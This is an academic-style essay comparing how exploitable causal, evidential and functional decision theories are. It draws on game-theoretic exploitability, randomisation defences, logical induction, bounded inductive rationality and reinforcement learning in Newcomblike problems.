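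In Adversarial Offer, the buyer risks $1 and the seller risks $2. The buyer loses an average of $0.25 to the seller, which is 25% of the buyer's stake and 12.5% of the seller's. The first percentage indicates how much the scheme hurts the buyer, and the second indicates how attractive it is to a seller with limited capital.

*Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel 2015) compares several measures of how incoherent a person's beliefs are overall. Some use Dutch book losses, and others use the distance to the nearest coherent set of beliefs. The Dutch book measures can disagree with each other. Suppose a man is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. He will pay $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and another $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. He is sure to lose $0.20, which is 10% of the tickets' total face value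 of $2. If he also makes the same mistake about an election, he loses $0.40 in total on tickets with a face value of $4, which is still 10%. If we divide by the face value of the largest single ticket instead, his score rises from 20% to 40%. Staffel favours this second method because the first can count only a person's worst mistake and ignore all the others.

A critic who scores decision theories must likewise choose between counting only the worst exploit and adding up all of them. If only the worst counts, a theory with one weakness can score the same as a theory with ten. If all of them count, the score depends on how hard critics have looked for exploits, and they have had longer to look for problems with CDT than with FDT.

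### Exploitability in games

Game theorists define "exploitability" exactly, using the value of a game as the baseline. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's winnings are the other's losses. Players may use mixed strategies, which choose among actions with set probabilities. By the minimax theorem, restated in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), each such game has a value, which is an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines a strategy's exploitability as how much more than the game's value a fully rational opponent can earn against it. Such an opponent plays a best response, which is a strategy that earns as much as possible against a given opponent.

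Rock-paper-scissors at $1 a round has a value of zero. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of $0.25 a round to an opponent who always plays paper. But always playing paper has an exploitability of $1, because scissors beats it every time. Choosing each action with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of zero.

The paper player looks good only because of her opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle strategies in this way. A table showing how decision theories do in a few famous problems has the same weakness, since each problem fixes what the predictor does.

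Adversarial Offer is zero-sum in money. The buyer can guarantee himself $0.50 on average by choosing a box with a coin toss the seller can't predict. The seller can hold him to that amount by filling one box at random, so the game is worth $0.50 to the buyer. If the seller predicts the buyer's choice correctly 75% of the time, the buyer does $0.25 worse on average than if he had declined, but $0.75 worse than the value of the game.

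Many other problems have no agreed value to use as a baseline. For example, when a blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 by carrying out her threat, the victim's loss is not her gain. Researchers also use the word "exploitability" for games that are not zero-sum, but there it measures how far the players are from a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The minimax guarantee also depends on the opponent being unable to foresee the result of a random choice, even if she knows the probabilities. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, imagine that Alice can inspect Bob's robot before she plays rock-paper-scissors against it. If she learns only that it plays each action with probability 1/3, she gains nothing. If she can also foresee the output of its random number generator,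 she wins $1 every round, even though the robot's strategy is the same.

The timing of the random choice matters too. Suppose Bob rolls a die to choose among three robots, which always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. Either kind of inspection then reveals what Alice will face, because the die has already landed.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let a be the probability that the seller's forecast is right in Adversarial Offer, and let x be the number of dollars she puts in each box that she expects the buyer not to choose. The box he buys is full only if she was wrong, so for each $1 sale:

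seller's average gain = 1 − (1 − a)x

With x = 3, this is 3a − 2, so she makes money only if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. But she doesn't need to put in that much. A CDT buyer always thinks at least one box is 50% likely to be full, and he values that box at x/2 − 1 or more after paying for it. He therefore buys whenever x is above 2. As x falls towards 2, the seller's gain approaches

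1 − 2(1 − a) = 2a − 1

As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, any accuracy above one half is therefore enough for the seller to profit. A seller who is right 55% of the time would lose $0.35 per sale if she put in $3, but she would make almost $0.10 if she put in $2.01.

The buyer can know exactly how accurate the seller is, as long as he believes she fills every box she doesn't expect him to buy.

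In XOR Blackmail, a payer facing a perfect forecast loses $1,000 × (1 − t) per rumour, where t is again the probability of termites. Now suppose the forecast is right with probability a, whatever the homeowner would do and whether or not she has termites. A payer then gets a letter if the house is sound and the forecast is right, or if the house has termites and the forecast is wrong:

payer's average loss per rumour = $1,000 × [(1 − t)a + t(1 − a)]

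EDT recommends paying the $1,000 only if termites, which would cost the homeowner $1,000,000, are at least 0.1 percentage points less likely given that she pays than given that she refuses. If t is 1%, the forecast needs to be right only about 51.3% of the time. The homeowner must also believe that the letter describes the sender's rule truthfully. A swindler who sent the letter to everyone could take $1,000 per rumour from her, but only because she believed something false.

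The table shows each agent's average loss per dollar the exploiter asks for. The boxes hold just over $2, and t is 1%.

| Accuracy of the forecast | CDT buyer, per sale | EDT homeowner, per rumour |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 cents | Nothing, because she refuses |
| 52% | 4 cents | 52 cents |
| 75% | 50 cents | 75 cents |
| 100% | $1.00 | 99 cents |

Even with a fixed denominator, the ranking depends on how accurate the predictor is. CDT does worse against very weak and nearly perfect predictors, and EDT does worse against those in between.

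The result also depends on how greedy the exploiter is. With a perfect forecast, the homeowner would pay any sum below $1,000,000, so a blackmailer could take nearly 99% of the largest sum at stake instead of 0.099%. The seller could take just under 50%, because CDT recommends paying $1 for a box only if it holds more than $2. If we measure each theory against the greediest exploiter, as game theorists would, EDT does worse than CDT even when losses are divided by the largest sum at stake.

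### Randomising as a defence

A causal decision theorist can avoid exploitation in Adversarial Offer by being completely unpredictable, but partial unpredictability isn't enough. Suppose the buyer lets a fair coin decide a fraction r of his purchases, and the seller can't predict the coin but predicts his other purchases with accuracy a. Her overall accuracy is r/2 + (1 − r)a, so the most she can make is just under (1 − r)(2a − 1) dollars per sale. Using the coin half the time therefore halves the most he can lose.

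CDT permits a coin toss only to break a tie between the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the seller may be able to prevent ties by always putting an extra cent in one box.

She could also leave both boxes empty whenever she expects him to toss a coin. This may backfire, because a buyer who suspects that both boxes are empty will decline. She can offset his suspicion by putting more money in the boxes she does fill. Suppose he is 80% confident that both boxes are empty. He must then think at least one box is at least 10% likely to be full, so CDT recommends buying it if a full box holds more than $10. She makes money if the box he buys is full less than about 10% of the time. This requires a much more accurate forecast than the original scheme, so the coin still makes exploitation harder.

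An agent who faces many such offers also needs a large supply of randomness. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, study matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins $1 from the other if the choices match and loses $1 if they differ. A player who correctly predicts her opponent's choice with probability p can gain an average of 2p − 1 dollars per round, the same formula as the seller's best gain.

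They measure randomness by its entropy, in bits, where one fair coin toss supplies one bit. Extending Budinich and Fortnow's *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011), they prove that if a player's choices over n rounds contain only (1 − ε)n bits, an opponent can win at least ε dollars per round on average. A player with 900 bits for 1,000 rounds can therefore lose at least $0.10 per round. The loss can exceed this minimum. For example, someone who independently chooses heads 75% of the time uses about 0.81 bits per round, so the theorem guarantees an opponent only $0.19 per round, but the best response wins $0.50.

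This result assumes an opponent with unlimited computing power. If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a program can expand a short secret seed into a long series of choices that no efficient opponent can distinguish from random ones. A CDT program could protect itself this way against a seller who doesn't know the seed. A seller who has the code and the seed can run the program to see which box it will choose. Programs that follow EDT or FDT don't need a secret seed, because they decline the offer.

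### How predictable people are

Most of the evidence on whether people can be unpredictable without a coin comes from rock-paper-scissors. The online program that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention had reportedly won about 62% of rounds that weren't draws by October 2020. A seller who predicted purchases that accurately would lose about $0.15 per sale if the boxes held $3, but could make up to $0.23 if they held just over $2. The models in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) also beat human players, by predicting each player's next move from a fixed number of earlier ones.

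Earlier experiments found some of the patterns that such programs can use. Participants in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (2016) played rock too often and tended to switch predictably after losing.

More recent results are mixed. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (2022), participants who faced an unexploitable opponent played roughly at random as a group, apart from a slight preference for rock. But the experimenters tested only for a few specific biases, so a program that looked for longer patterns might still have beaten these players.

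*Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa, 2026) examined 216 sequences of moves from nine people. Most sequences were less complex than the reference level, but a few exceeded it when the participants played against other people. The sample is small, and complexity doesn't translate directly into money lost, so the 2020 figure is still more useful for estimating a rate.

How predictable a player is may depend on whether the player loses anything by it. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (2025) describes macaques that played against computers choosing each action with equal probability. The macaques ended up playing the same hand more than 90% of the time. At $1 a round, a best response would have taken at least $0.80 per round from them, but they lost nothing on average, because every strategy breaks even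 against that opponent. In another experiment in the article, people played against computers with regular patterns and typically needed tens of rounds to gain a visible advantage. A seller who meets a buyer only once may therefore predict much less accurately than the online program, which can learn from a player's earlier moves.

### What a rate can rank

Rates are most useful for comparing theories within a single problem. In Adversarial Offer, followers of EDT and FDT lose nothing, and followers of CDT lose up to 2a − 1 dollars for every dollar they spend. No choice of denominator reverses that ranking, because zero divided by any stake is zero. In XOR Blackmail, followers of CDT and FDT lose nothing, and followers of EDT lose money. Whether CDT or EDT is more exploitable overall depends on the denominator, the predictor's accuracy and the sum requested.

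FDT's followers lose nothing in either case, but this doesn't show that nobody can exploit them. A known exploit gives only a lower bound on a theory's exploitability. Finding the exact figure requires knowing the best possible exploit, which researchers can calculate for some games. *StratFormer* (2026), for example, uses Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and 936 distinct situations in which a player may have to act. Nobody has a similar list of every situation that a decision theory must handle.

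A low rate also doesn't mean that a theory gives good advice. *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* (Konek 2022) makes a similar point about beliefs. Joshua knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time, but he is 20% confident in both heads and tails. He will therefore sell a $1 ticket on each for $0.20 and lose $0.60 whichever way the coin lands, or 30% of the $2 total face value. If he became 50% confident in each, nobody could make a Dutch book against him, but neither confidence would match the chances he knows.

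But suppose he must use his confidence in heads to choose between two gambles. Gamble F pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and gamble G loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. At 20% confidence he picks G, which is worth 4.6 on average given how the coin really behaves. At 50% he picks F, which is worth only 3.8. Moving from 20% to 50% makes him less exploitable but leads him to a worse choice. Similarly, someone who never risks a loss has a rate of zero but turns down good offers.

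Making oneself harder to predict can also have drawbacks. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob each make $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps her money. She can pay $2,000 to inspect the robot first. If the inspection reveals exactly what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which both do better on average than without a loan.

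If the inspection reveals only the robot's probabilities, Bob is tempted to make the robot defect about one time in six, the highest rate at which lending still breaks even for Alice. She then can't recover the cost of the inspection, so she doesn't lend. The private randomness that would protect Bob's robot in Adversarial Offer loses him a profitable deal here. A rate of exploitation leaves out that loss, because nobody has taken anything from him.

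## Long-run guarantees and learning experiments

A loss per encounter doesn't show how long the losses will continue. A buyer who loses an average of $0.25 per box in Adversarial Offer might buy ten boxes and then learn to decline. A weaker test would let an agent lose money sometimes, as long as nobody can take unlimited money from it.

### Three kinds of long-run loss

Suppose Alan, Ben and Carl face the offer in every round, and each purchase loses the buyer $0.25 on average. Alan buys in the first ten rounds and never again. Ben buys in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so his mistakes become rarer but never stop. Carl buys in every round.

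| | Loss after 100 rounds | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | The total is finite |
| Ben | $2.50 | $25 | $250 | The total has no limit, but the average per round tends to zero |
| Carl | $25 | $2,500 | $250,000 | The average stays at $0.25 per round |

A causal decision theorist who treats each round separately is in Carl's position, because CDT recommends a purchase whatever he believes about the seller's forecast, so experience doesn't help him. But a sure loss can be as harmless as Alan's. Bill Gates is certain to lose if he takes all of Ivan's endless bets, but he loses only $1.

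### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies a test of this kind to beliefs about mathematics. An ordinary Dutch book is too easy to make against such beliefs. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), points out that the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the agent doesn't. Someone who is 50% confident that the 87,653rd digit of π is odd will lose to a bookmaker who has computed it.

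In the weaker test, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical sentence each day, and must buy and sell at those prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process lists more and more theorems. A trader exploits the agent if the possible values of the trader's holdings have a lower limit but no upper limit over time. A value is possible if it results from some assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems listed so far.

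An agent meets the **logical induction criterion** if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can work out its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

For example, suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence appears on the list of theorems on day 10, the trader has by then risked only $5. After 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing, so it exploits the agent.

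The lower limit excludes traders who profit only by taking ever larger risks. Suppose a price keeps swinging between two levels, and a trader repeatedly buys shares when it is low and sells them when it is high, trading 10 shares the first time, then 100, then 1,000. The amount at risk has no limit, so this trader doesn't count as an exploiter. A trader who follows the same pattern but never holds more than one share would count. An agent who meets the criterion therefore can't let its prices swing forever, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price converges.

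### Why the trader's computing power matters

A trader with unlimited computing power could exploit any agent whose prices come from a program. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if the agent prices it below $0.50 today. A trader with enough time could run the agent's program, learn the price in advance, and so know whether the sentence is true. If the price is close to $0.50, the trader makes about $0.50 per share, and it can repeat this with a new sentence of the same form each time the last one pays out.

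An efficient trader doesn't have time to do this, but it could still win if it could use the exact price to decide, buying below $0.50 and selling otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prevent this by requiring the size of each order to change continuously with the price. A trader that would buy at one price and sell at another must then do neither at some price in between. The agent's prices for such sentences approach $0.50. Like the contents of Skalse's boxes, the truth of these sentences depends on the agent's own verdict, but here the agent can avoid unlimited losses.

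To construct an agent that meets the criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the efficient traders and give each one a budget. They combine the traders into a single "supertrader", with less weight on those further down the list, and include more of them each day. The agent then chooses prices at which the supertrader can make so little profit each day that the total over all days is finite. This takes more computing time than any individual trader has.

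Whichever side can run the other's program has the advantage. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows that for any fixed trading program, someone can construct a series of prices on which every position it takes loses money. Suppose the program buys one share at $100 and the price drops to $90. It then shorts one share and the price rises to $99, so it has lost $19 in total. Conversely, a trader who has the program that generates the prices can profit at every step, provided the price always moves.

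The criterion limits each efficient trader to a finite total gain, so the agent's losses to that trader resemble Alan's, though the total may be enormous. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long the agent will take to price it permanently close to $1.

Also, the criterion covers beliefs, not choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that an agent could use such prices to estimate whether an opponent will cooperate before the agent finds a proof either way. But the agent would still need a rule for acting on the estimate, and CDT and EDT may disagree about that rule if the agent's action affects what the opponent does.

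### Testing hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the idea to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. Before choosing, it estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two conditions:

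- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it infinitely often by following its advice, and the total by which the rewards fall short of the promises grows without limit.

The agent can therefore keep rejecting a hypothesis's attractive promises only if the rewards keep falling short of them. Judged by rewards alone, a good hypothesis would look bad if the agent tested it only in rounds where every option was poor. If its promises are accurate, however, they are low in those rounds, so the low rewards don't count against it.

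One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth, but each one receives a small allowance that eventually lets it bid again. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, group this theory with logical induction as models that use markets to describe agents with limited computing power, and propose new learning algorithms of the same kind.

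Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with a simplified Adversarial Offer. One option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this round, and 0 otherwise, so anyone who takes it gets nothing. The agent learns to take the safe option as follows:

1. One hypothesis always recommends the safe option and promises 0.5. It keeps its promise in every test.
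2. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only a finite number of times, so from some round onwards its own estimate is at least 0.5.
3. Its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average in the long run, so its average reward must also reach at least 0.5.
4. The other option always pays 0, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes the safe option must approach 100%.

The same proof works whenever an efficient program can find an option in each round and a reward which that option guarantees. In the original Adversarial Offer, declining guarantees a reward of zero, so the agent's average loss can't stay above zero in the long run. Only the hypotheses need to be efficient, so the seller, unlike the traders in logical induction, can have unlimited computing power.

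The guarantee allows losses like Ben's because the agent never stops testing. With one schedule of allowances that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most about 24 in total over the first million rounds, where the maximum reward per round is 1. That limit keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

The guarantee is also weak when every option is risky. In rock-paper-scissors at $1 a round, no action guarantees anything better than losing $1, so the theory allows an agent to lose every round to an opponent who foresees its moves. If the agent can also choose its move by rolling a die whose result the opponent can't foresee, it will learn to break even.

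### Which choices the guarantee favours

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking one box guarantees $1,000,000, so the agent learns to take one box. A hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and predicts a payoff of $1,001,000 fails every test. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their agents generally act as EDT recommends in problems of this kind.

That should include XOR Blackmail if the agent decides after the letter arrives. With a perfect forecast, an agent that pays loses only $1,000, far less than it would lose by refusing. It therefore learns to pay, although the theory is supposed to protect it from schemes to extract money. If it instead chose a policy at the start of each termite rumour, it would learn to refuse, because payers lose more on average. So the guarantee protects the agent only if a round begins before the letter arrives.

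A causal decision theorist might prefer to measure regret, the extra reward the agent would have received from the best option with everything else held fixed. Learning researchers often require average regret to tend to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard using a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will one-box. One-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing is worth p/4 more. An agent that always one-boxes gets 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, since two-boxing would have given it 1. An agent that always two-boxes gets 1/4 and has no regret. Minimising regret therefore minimises reward in this problem, though a convinced two-boxer would attribute the low reward to the predictor, not to a bad choice.

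### Learners whose rewards depend on their policy

Some common learning algorithms behave more like the two-boxer. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In a **Newcomblike decision process**, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it takes each action in each state.

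For example, if self-driving cars switch at random between careful and aggressive driving, careful driving may look better because it prevents accidents and other drivers don't know which style a car is using that day. But if the cars always drive carefully, people may start cutting in front of them once they learn this.

Bell and colleagues examined "value-based" learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that any policy such a learner settles on must be ratifiable, provided the learner keeps exploring every action and its estimates become accurate. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that policy.

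In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 with probability p, where p is again the agent's probability of one-boxing, and two-boxing always pays 5 more. A learner with p = 0.9 earns 9 on average when it one-boxes and 14 when it two-boxes, so it shifts towards two-boxing, and the predictor puts the prize in the box less often. The only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, which earns 5 per round, while always one-boxing would earn 10. The learner's loss relative to the best policy is therefore constant, like Carl's.

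This result requires a predictor that responds to the probabilities but can't foresee which action the learner will randomly pick. If the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, and one-boxing earns more each time the learner tries it. A learner that stops exploring might also settle on one-boxing, since it may never find out what two-boxing would pay.

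### Learners that never settle

Some value-based learners can't settle on any policy. In one version of Death in Damascus, a traveller scores 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him, and Death chooses each city with the same probability as the traveller. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy learner takes the action that currently looks best, apart from occasional random trials, so it never chooses the two cities with equal probability. It therefore can't settle on a policy if it keeps exploring.

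A "softmax" learner can mix actions because it gives every action some probability, with more for those with higher estimates. It starts out nearly random and becomes more decisive as a setting called the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo scores 5. The best policy in this version, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They lowered the temperature at different speeds, with 20,000 runs for most speeds and 510,000 for each one they examined more closely. The learner reliably found the best policy within 5,000 rounds if the temperature fell slowly enough.

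Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. A softmax learner that gets close to this policy tends to move away again, and they proved that it almost surely never settles.

Bell and colleagues also tried rock-paper-scissors with scores of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, against an opponent who plays each action with the same probability as the learner. Always playing rock scores 0, because every round is a draw, but it isn't ratifiable because paper would win. Playing all three equally often is ratifiable, but averages (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner that explored 1% of the time switched between actions in longer and longer cycles. Five runs with a softmax learner also suggested that it wouldn't settle, but they couldn't prove this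 for either learner.

Opponents who are also learning cause a similar problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the values a learner estimates change as its opponents learn, so its estimates may not settle even with infinite data. Old data also misleads the learner because it records how its opponents used to behave.

### Scoring policies by their worst case

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores whole policies instead of single actions. When it has no basis for assigning probabilities to different environments, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

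The agent faced a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. It took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. However, it had nothing to learn, because it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy. Any agent that had this information and compared the average rewards of whole policies would do the same. The experiment therefore shows a way to avoid the problem that Bell and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that an agent can learn to one-box from experience.

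A second experiment did involve learning. One arm of a gambling machine paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm also occasionally deducted 1,000 points. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesian agents that started with a definite probability that the world was risky. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows whether the world is risky.

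| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case agent | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian agent that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian agent that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case agent | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian agent that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the worst-case agent when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong, but it led to large losses when most worlds were safe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their limits on regret still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so they have not shown that the agent does better than a constant loss per round.

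### Single choices, traps and penalties for learning

A guarantee about long-run average loss doesn't constrain any particular choice. If an agent declines the seller's offer in every round after the first million, its average loss still tends to zero, however badly it did before. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a homeowner who will receive only one letter about termites. It also doesn't determine what someone facing MacAskill's Bomb should do, since she will never meet a predictor again.

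Learning can also be fatal. Suppose a hypothesis recommends drinking from an unmarked bottle and always promises a reward of 1. An agent that expects less than 1 must eventually drink from it. If the bottle contains poison that makes every later reward 0, the agent still meets the guarantee, because no later option guarantees more than 0. Leike and Hutter's environments that stop all rewards after one wrong action raise the same difficulty. The theory of bounded inductive rationality isn't designed to avoid such traps, because its agents consider only the reward in the current round.

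Finally, a predictor might penalise learning itself. Alexander and colleagues describe environments that run an untrained copy of the agent and give it a false history, for example one in which every past reward was 0. Such an environment could penalise the real agent whenever its action differed from the copy's. It would never penalise an agent that always did the same thing, but it would penalise one that had learned from its rewards whenever that learning changed its action.
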